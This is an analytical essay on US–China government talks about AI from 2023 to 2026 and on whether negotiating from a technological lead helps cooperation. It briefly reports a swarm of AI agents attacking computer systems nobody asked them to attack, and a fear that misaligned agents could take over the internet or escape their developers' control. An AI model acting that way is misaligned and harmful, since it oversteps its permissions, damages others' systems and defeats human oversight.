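# US–China talks on generative AI: whether negotiating from a lead helps or hinders cooperation

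## How AI came onto the US–China agenda, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2023 their governments have held a handful of official talks about its risks. Diplomats and security officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks then lapsed until September 2026, when the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier took up the subject during trade negotiations. A few days later, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to establish an AI dialogue and an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

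American officials attribute the talks to America's lead in the technology, while Chinese officials speak of two leading AI powers that ought to work together. If China is negotiating because of that lead, losing it would weaken the talks. But Washington does damage every time it mentions the lead if hearing about it is what makes Beijing wary.

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions after training on large amounts of data. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. Private companies build these models, which is unusual for a technology that governments treat as strategic. Neither government has yet given one agency both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results, according to Asia Society's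 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, so it is often unclear which officials should talk to each other.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. In Track 2, scholars, scientists and former officials meet but cannot commit their governments to anything. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Such meetings can give both sides a shared vocabulary years before their governments need one, but a subject reaches the official agenda only when one government proposes it and the other accepts.

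The side that proposes talks looks keener and may have to make concessions to get agreement, so both governments have a reason to say that the other one asked. The level of the talks also matters, because presidents can order their bureaucracies to talk, but lower-level officials have to work out the definitions and procedures. The forum determines whose staff take part and what other business is on the agenda. The name given to the subject can widen or narrow what the parties think they have agreed to discuss.

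After a meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. Most of what is publicly known about US–China AI talks comes from these readouts, which seldom match. A point that appears in both is reasonably reliable, but one that appears in only one readout may be an agreement, a hope or a private understanding, and only the governments' later actions show which.

### From Bletchley Park to Lima, 2023–24

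Britain brought American and Chinese officials together to discuss frontier AI at the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China over objections from within the Conservative Party, including from the former prime minister Liz Truss. He argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, appeared at the opening session along with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and told the delegates that countries of any size have equal rights to develop and use AI.

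The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a short text acknowledging that the most capable AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. China did not join the smaller group that agreed on the second day of the summit to work with companies on testing new models. The declaration created no obligation between Washington and Beijing, but because Britain had asked them both to take part, neither had to approach the other.

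Two weeks later, on 15 November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met at Woodside, California, around the San Francisco summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. The White House reported in its readout that the two leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks. The Chinese government listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results of the meeting but did not specify its scope. According to the same Chinese readout, Xi objected to US export controls, which require a government licence to sell advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad.

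The dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, led the US delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation, rather than an official from the ministry's arms control department or from one of the several agencies that regulate AI in China. Regulators and planners, including the science ministry and the cyberspace administration, attended in support.

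Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post that compares the two readouts, infers from the seating that Beijing treated AI as one more part of the general relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised matter of security and risk. The inference is plausible, and the readouts fit it. The Americans called the session "candid and constructive" and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional and constructive" and said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of global rules for AI. The Americans did not endorse that and, as Geopolitechs observes, preferred to talk about building global consensus rather than about rules and standards. The session produced no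 joint statement or project.

That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time. It never met while Biden was in office.

The one substantive point of agreement in the Biden period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at the APEC summit in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and Chinese government readouts both included this, together with a line about developing military AI prudently. The commitment covers only nuclear use, and neither text provides a way to verify it. Even so, in mid-2026 the Asia Society analysts still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

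They also argue that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration because generalists from the foreign-policy staff ran it, and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them had a stake in keeping it going. This probably contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of plain lack of interest. The promised second round had not taken place even under the administration that set the channel up. Geopolitechs notes that after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington was lukewarm about reviving the dialogue, and the two governments argued about chips and computing power instead.

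### The Beijing summit, May 2026

In the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a limited set of users access to Mythos, a model that exposed major security weaknesses in software and led banks to hurry to repair their systems. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, several specialists connect the release with the sudden interest in talks. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society, says Chinese officials first took Mythos for American hype, or for a pretext to restrict Chinese access. Later, she says, they began to worry that US firms would build powerful cyber tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, sees greater concern in both capitals. These are outsiders' interpretations of the two governments' motives, but the timing supports them.

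Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the fullest American account of their AI discussion in a television interview from the summit. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. He also said that China was interested because America was ahead, and doubted that there would be any such discussion if China led. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News in an interview reproduced by Geopolitechs that the leaders had talked about guardrails and that there might be some, but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

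Neither interview was an official readout, and the formal announcement came from Beijing on 19 May. Answering a question at a daily briefing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo described the countries as "two leading AI powers" that needed to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. The article does not mention a protocol, non-state actors or either country's lead. The Americans had in mind a joint effort to keep dangerous tools from third parties, while the Chinese had in mind a general conversation between peers.

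The White House issued no matching statement on the dialogue, which the Asia Society analysts took as a sign that Washington was less ready for it than Beijing. The White House's summit fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presents the visit as a gain for American farmers, workers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations found the same split across the summit as a whole, writing in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that Washington came away promoting deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

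By July the two sides were also giving opposite accounts of who wanted the talks. Bessent had said in May that China was drawn to them by the American lead. Chinese state media and commentators, as summarised by Asia Times, said that the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, having just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The public record does not show which government first proposed the subject in 2026, and neither account should count as evidence, because each side would want people to believe its own.

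### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 21 July Reuters reported that talks would take place in September, before a visit by Xi to the United States. Four of its sources said that Bessent would lead the American side, so the new dialogue would not return to the people who had run the old one. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relayed the report, these would be the first AI talks between the two countries under Trump. Triolo expected a first meeting to produce little beyond basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

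Bessent had a role in the AI dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which the president had put him in charge of as Treasury secretary. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical case for moving AI out of the 2024 round's framework of diplomacy and scientific exchange, since the trade teams had met often and their channel was relatively stable. They also expected the change to shift the talks toward trade-related matters, including export controls. The Asia Society analysts were more worried about capacity. The Treasury had never had a major role in AI within the US government, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate the many agencies that wanted to take part.

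The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. The Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end: the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) is slightly more specific, reporting that the officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns.

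Four days later, China's commerce ministry gave the exchange more formal standing. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must mean first in this forum, because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. In the Chinese text, which Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* took from state television, the spokesperson also named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leads. The same statement covered reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement.

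The negotiators' rank had risen since Geneva, from a White House senior director and a foreign ministry department head to a cabinet secretary and a vice-premier, who can get a president's attention. But these officials spend most of their time together on tariffs, and AI was now discussed alongside the two countries' trade issues. That makes it easier for either side to hold back on AI until it gets something on, say, chips or minerals, a tactic known as issue linkage. A forum of arms controllers would have had fewer trade concessions to offer.

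Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. This time both governments published the outcome on AI, within hours of each other on 26 September. The American text is in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times quotes its AI passage in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two texts are closely parallel, so their differences are easy to see.

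| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Channel | for SI incidents | for AI-related incidents |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had been promoting the change, arguing that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and had said that all US documents would use the new term. Only the US government has adopted it. The Chinese announcement did not use the term. China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert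 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and Xi still spoke of AI in November.

In ordinary use, "superintelligence" (SI) means AI far beyond human ability, which would exclude most of the models that have caused trouble so far. The Trump administration uses the term for advanced AI in general. Because neither announcement includes a definition, a channel for "SI incidents" and a channel for "AI-related incidents" might cover the same events or quite different ones.

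Another change of wording favoured China. In May the White House had described the relationship as resting on "fairness and reciprocity". In the September fact sheet it changed this to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three principles that Xi later repeated in Shenzhen. Respect, or mutual respect, appears regularly in Chinese statements about the relationship and is close to what Beijing means by talking as equals. Governments concede such words easily, and in November Bessent went back to "balance and reciprocity". Still, the American side accepted "respect" in writing at the meeting that established the AI dialogue.

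The summit also called for faster work on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts in the article saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

At the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether China was changing its position on AI cooperation. The reporter said that China had long favoured broad multilateral cooperation, with ethical norms and human control, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new mechanism seemed closer to the American idea. Guo did not address the comparison. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo said that China would keep communicating with the United States through the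 intergovernmental dialogue and that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. China had accepted the narrower bilateral arrangement while still supporting broader multilateral governance, and nothing required it to choose between them.

### Bessent's speech, Shenzhen and the November round

The September announcements left nearly all the detail for November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account belonging to Chinese state television, quoted people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short and specific issues would have to wait for the next round. Its post, carried by Wallstreetcn as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out three possible lines of work. The two countries could agree on how to classify AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major one. They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if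 a government fails to report one. They could also place AI governance in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the US–China AI dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. In 2024 that department had been the foreign ministry itself. The reply is a small piece of evidence that responsibility had moved elsewhere, but it is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

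Bessent described the American expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported prepared remarks in which Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Treasury secretary expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Bessent also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The speech included a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

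The American list overlaps with the Chinese one on incidents and little else. It includes testing before release, which the Chinese list does not, and EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned such testing either. The wish for a wider framework with more countries appears only in the Chinese post. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent had explained the talks mainly by pointing to the American lead, but by November his reported remarks emphasised misunderstanding and shared risk. Trump had not made the same shift, and at the September summit he had expressed reluctance to add guardrails for fear of losing American leadership.

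Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the end of the APEC leaders' meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the two countries' "constructive" relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

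Trump publicly warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the claim needs confirmation from a government text before anyone relies on it.

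Bessent made a more specific claim the next day. The Treasury secretary told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope of the understanding in two ways, first as "any military decisions that SI makes" and elsewhere as "major" military operations. These are very different commitments, since a modern military makes many small decisions with the help of software. Either would go well beyond Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

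Beijing's published account does not confirm this, at least not in Xi's remark on AI. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi says the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general statement about what the two countries should do on AI, and it mentions neither weapons nor armed forces. At Lima, both governments had put the same point about nuclear use in writing. For Shenzhen, there is an American official's spoken account and a less specific Chinese sentence, so the military understanding is best treated as an American claim that China has not publicly confirmed.

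It is also unclear whether the round promised for November took place as a separate session. According to EconoTimes, the two governments had still not announced a separate date on 17 November. A week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, the caption to Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as due that month. No report of a separate session had appeared by early December.

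In September the White House promised an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times took at the time to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent likewise said before the meeting that it would advance the dialogue. On that reading, which seems the likelier one, Washington has kept its promise. Beijing had announced a "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of officials. Neither government has published a definition of a major risk or a threshold for reporting an incident, work that the Chinese negotiators said they were putting off until November.

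Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent promised to approach it with "a very realistic point of view". AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the topics for that meeting.

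## The case for talking from a position of strength

A government negotiates from a position of strength when it enters talks with an advantage that the other side recognises and would make concessions to reduce or contain. Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the AI talks in May in these terms, saying in a television interview that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with China because "we are in the lead" (Breaking The News, *Bessent*, 2026).

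In the same interview Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". Lawder reports that the plan was also to build American best practices and values into the models and then spread them around the world. Bessent set out the wider doctrine that summer in a speech to the Economic Club of New York, published as *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*. He does not mention the talks with China, but he lists AI among the industries in which America must lead and warns that a country that does not help write the rules of the next economy will have to live under someone else's. On this view, the lead brings China to the talks and lets America set most of the agenda.

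The interview is weak evidence for the first half of that claim. America also led in 2024, when the Geneva talks lapsed, and in 2025, when the two governments held no talks, so its lead alone cannot explain why talks revived in May 2026. Bessent's account is more plausible if Mythos made Chinese officials see a general American advantage as a specific threat.

The Biden administration applied the phrase to its whole China policy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in March 2021 that competition, cooperation and confrontation with China all required the United States to engage it "from a position of strength". He meant alliances and investment at home as much as technology. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".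 The administration imposed sweeping chip controls the next month and held AI talks with China in Geneva nineteen months later.

Outside government, the fullest version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that built Mythos. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries, until even its rivals found it better to accept the offer than to compete.

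Amodei became more cautious about the speed of AI development in 2026 for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that could overlap: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

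Amodei holds that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply. The reply quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. On this view, Chinese developers might lose control of their systems or, if they kept it, could dominate the democracies militarily. Amodei therefore also wanted measures to slow China, which would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

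The latest version of this argument is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. In it, Amodei (2026) asks the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote applauds the White House for agreeing to the incident channel.

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei's position is contradictory because he asks for China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Amodei's supporters would answer that holding China back is what makes cooperation possible. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gave a simpler explanation, saying that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese competitors. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on China, which is a good reason to check each step of the argument.

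### Acheson, Bell and the right moment to negotiate

The argument took its modern form early in 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. When Dean Acheson, President Truman's secretary of state, faced calls for new talks with Moscow, he replied that Soviet leaders kept only agreements that recorded existing facts, so the West first had to create "situations of strength" where it was weak. NSC 68, a secret policy paper sent to Truman that April, recommended a large rise in military spending, more aid to allies and work on a hydrogen bomb.

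Bessent credits strength with bringing the other side to the talks. Acheson was more concerned with what happens afterwards, and thought a bargain would last only if the balance of power supported it. A lead could have either effect without the other.

Coral Bell, an Australian scholar and former diplomat, followed the policy through its first decade in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). Bell wrote that the phrase had "haunted Western diplomacy since 1950", a line quoted in the Kirkus Reviews notice of the book. Bell thought it appealed to Americans because it mixed two ideas of diplomacy, one of compromise and reconciliation and the other of war continued by other means. It let a politician promise both talks and toughness. Bell judged that by 1960 the West was in a much worse position to negotiate than it had been at the start.

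Michael Wesley explains why in a chapter of *Power and International Relations* (2014), Ball and Lee's volume of essays on Bell. Bell concluded that the Western allies could neither build the strength they wanted nor choose the right time to use it. NATO's members never raised the forces that even their minimum plans called for. Choosing the time is hard in any case, because a government that is behind wants to catch up before it negotiates, while one that is ahead can hope to be further ahead next year. Bell was, in effect, warning that officials may never decide they are strong enough to negotiate. Sullivan's target of a lead "as large as possible" has the same problem, because it doesn't specify how large a lead is large enough to use.

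The warning does not fully apply to AI. Bell put much of the blame on the difficulty of getting a group of democracies to pay for armies, whereas America's lead in AI rests mainly on a few companies in one country. Bell also grew less worried about the authoritarian side's advantages as the Cold War went on, and approved of Ronald Reagan's handling of the Soviet Union in the 1980s, which advocates of negotiating from strength often cite.

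### The argument step by step

Its advocates rarely set the whole argument out. Assembled from what Bessent and Amodei have said, it runs roughly like this:

1. China fears what America may build.
2. That fear makes China want information about American models, and restraint in how America develops and uses them.
3. America can offer some of both at little risk to itself.
4. Being ahead gives America time to spend on safety.
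5. If China refuses to agree, America can believably threaten to race on.

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Otherwise, the advocates have not said what would count against their position, so the tests have to come from what their claims imply.

How much Chinese leaders fear an American lead depends on the capability involved. Bauschard points out that a system able to attack the other side's networks without being detected or countered would matter far more between governments than a better score on a mathematics test. Mythos is closer to such a system. Chinese leaders must also doubt that they can catch up soon, or they would simply wait. If Bessent is right to doubt that the two sides would be talking with China in the lead, China's interest in talks should rise when America produces something China cannot match and fade as Chinese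 models draw level. If Beijing kept pressing for talks after drawing level, Bessent would have been wrong about its motive.

Instead of negotiating, a frightened government can spend more on its own chips and models, or try to stop the leader. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on what China might do if it came to think that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This is a scenario, not evidence that Beijing is planning any of these things. But it does mean that the argument for negotiating from strength holds only if the lead is large enough to worry China and small enough that China does not feel it is running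 out of time.

China's requests support the argument only in part. The Chinese negotiators' list for November included classifying risks and reporting incidents, so they seem to want information. But it included no request for American companies to hold back their models. The restraint Beijing has openly demanded from the US is on export controls, the one thing Amodei wants to keep.

The claim that America can make offers without giving up much is plausible for the items now under discussion. A warning that a model has escaped its developer's control would help China protect its networks without revealing how to build the model. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed is less clear-cut, because a good test of whether a model can hack is also a guide to getting it to hack. The claim would fail if Chinese laboratories used shared tests to make their models more capable, or if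 American officials found that they could share nothing useful without that happening. Offers that require little of America may also be worth little to China, which would probably give more in return for chips than for advice on testing.

Amodei's own figures are the strongest reason to doubt that America has time to spare. In a passage of the November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. If every American company delayed it by six weeks and China carried on, they would lose between 12 and 23 per cent of their lead.

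America can delay advanced AI on its own by as many months as it leads China. If making the technology safe enough takes longer, China has to agree to the remaining months. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the necessary delay is 12 to 24 months and America's lead is 6 to 12 months, the lead is long enough only if both are 12 months. In every other case, America needs China's agreement to cover a shortfall of up to 18 months.

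Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the shortfall is far larger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the lead over China. Nobody knows S, the length of slowdown needed, and Lifland's estimate is a judgement about unsolved research problems. But the larger S is, the less useful the lead is as a substitute for an agreement, and the more urgent an agreement becomes. Amodei's position would look better if safety researchers solved their main problems within months, or if the lead proved to be several years.

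The threat to race on works only if China believes that America would carry it out, and that America would slow down if China agreed. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes the threat more believable but the promise to slow down less so. If Washington means to widen its lead whatever Beijing does, Beijing gains nothing by agreeing. Amodei's warnings have the opposite effect. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A Chinese official who reads that will conclude that racing on would endanger America too, and may wait for the Americans to slow down on their own. Evidence that Beijing was waiting for this, or that it expected America to race regardless of any deal, would count against the last step of the argument.

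### Three versions

The people who hold this view disagree about when to talk and whether the lead itself is for sale.

Acheson's policy, like Amodei's in 2024, was to get ahead first and offer terms later. A large enough lead would let America set most of the terms, but Bell's warning applies most strongly to this version of negotiating from strength. This approach also fits badly with Amodei's own timetable. If AI matters most geopolitically over the next three to five years, a government that spends those years widening its lead will begin serious talks after the most dangerous models exist.

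Bessent is negotiating while the United States leads, as the Biden administration did in Geneva and as Amodei now recommends. Export controls stay in place while the two sides discuss shared dangers. Such talks can start at once because neither side has to give up much, and they can produce results like the incident channel. Limits on the models themselves are harder to negotiate this way because they require leverage, which is something one side can grant, withhold or threaten to change the other's choice. If Washington will never reduce its lead, the lead may get China to attend a meeting, but China cannot get Washington to narrow it by agreeing to limits.

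Bessent's comments after Shenzhen point to another difficulty. In the interview reported by AsiaOne, the Treasury secretary said that the reported understanding on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". If so, the two presidents agreed because both wanted the same thing, not because of the US lead. In the same interview, he defended the lead as the best protection against Chinese models used in cyberattacks, which is a reason to stay ahead whether or not the two countries are talking.

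A third group would trade part of the lead for an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI development and to use that threat to get a deal that binds both countries. Export controls would then be open to negotiation, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place.

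Lifland would have America give up some of its lead by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, before China has offered anything. The pause would gain time and show Beijing that America is serious. America would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then go as slowly as it could without losing. America could risk such a pause because of its lead. The danger is that China uses the pause to catch up while its diplomats keep the talks going, and with a lead of 6 to 12 months, America would not have long to find out whether this was happening.

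China's response to a concession would help settle the dispute between Amodei and those who would trade. If Beijing accepted checkable limits on its frontier models in return for chips, refusing to loosen export controls would look like a missed opportunity. If it took the chips and kept racing, Amodei would have been right to refuse. Neither government has announced such an offer.

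## The case for talking as equals

Chinese officials object to negotiating from strength, regardless of which side is ahead. In their view, a government that opens talks by announcing its advantage treats the other side as inferior. Some scholars outside the Chinese government argue more practically that public pressure makes it harder for Beijing to accept even terms that would suit it.

### Yang Jiechi's reply at Anchorage

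The Biden administration held its first high-level meeting with Chinese officials in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 March 2021. The White House had said beforehand that it was talking from a "position of strength", according to DW's *Is the US trying to turn China into a pariah?* Neither Blinken nor Sullivan repeated the phrase when they opened the meeting. They complained about Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan, cyberattacks and the coercion of American allies, according to the transcript, Blinken and Sullivan's *Joint Summit Remarks* (2021).

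Yang Jiechi, then China's most senior diplomat, replied that the United States "does not have the qualification" to speak to China from a position of strength, and had not had it 20 or 30 years earlier either. America's advantage over China was far larger then, so Yang cannot have meant that China had caught up. In the same session, Yang said that China's output per head was still a small fraction of America's and called the United States "the champion" at cyberattacks. Yang objected to China being talked down to by any country, however strong, after what it had suffered from foreigners in the past.

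Wang Yi, the foreign minister, also complained that Washington had announced sanctions over Hong Kong just before the Chinese delegation left home. He wondered aloud whether the Americans were trying "to gain some advantage", and pointed out that the delegation had come at America's invitation.

Afterwards the State Department used the phrase again in a statement quoted by the Juneau Empire, saying it was dealing with Beijing "from a position of strength". A Chinese spokesman said the Americans had provoked the exchange. Yet the talks ran into a second day, and *Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi Hold China-U.S. High-level Strategic Dialogue* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an agreement to set up a joint working group on climate change. By the Chinese account, at least, the public quarrel did not stop the two sides from reaching some agreement in private.

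### Equality, development and control in Chinese documents

At Anchorage the Chinese delegation had also said that nobody could deprive the Chinese people of their right to a better life. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit, applies the same idea to AI. It lists mutual respect and equality among its principles and calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use the technology, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It also opposes technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures", and "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back.

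If developing AI is a right, an export control violates it, and Washington cannot answer the complaint by showing that the control is narrow or well designed. Xi made the point again in Shanghai in July 2026, when he objected to the "overstretching" of national security and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Fortune, 2026). Yang had made the charge about national security in nearly the same words at Anchorage.

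The Initiative also requires that AI always remain under human control. Alongside this requirement, it calls for testing by level of risk and for systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but it proposes no limit on how capable models may become. A government could meet the requirement while developing more capable models as fast as it liked, provided that people could still direct and stop them.

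The Initiative contained much of the American agenda before anyone in Washington proposed it. Bessent's protocol of May 2026 was meant to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists, and the Initiative had already called for joint work against misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) adds information-sharing and emergency response for AI safety risks, and platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. China therefore endorsed these aims before Mythos alarmed anyone, which counts against the idea that only American strength made Beijing interested. But endorsing an aim in a global declaration is easy, and is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a bilateral agreement.

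Safety is also a small part of the plan, the main subject of only one of its 13 points. Most of the others concern development, including computing infrastructure, data, energy and access for poorer countries. One calls for removing "technology barriers". The plan makes the United Nations the main channel for governance.

China has since built its own channel. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation is based in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists 10 African and 12 Asian states among the founders, alongside Russia, Belarus, Serbia,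 Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, had signed by the end of the month. Any sovereign state may join, so the organisation does not formally break China's own rule against exclusive groups.

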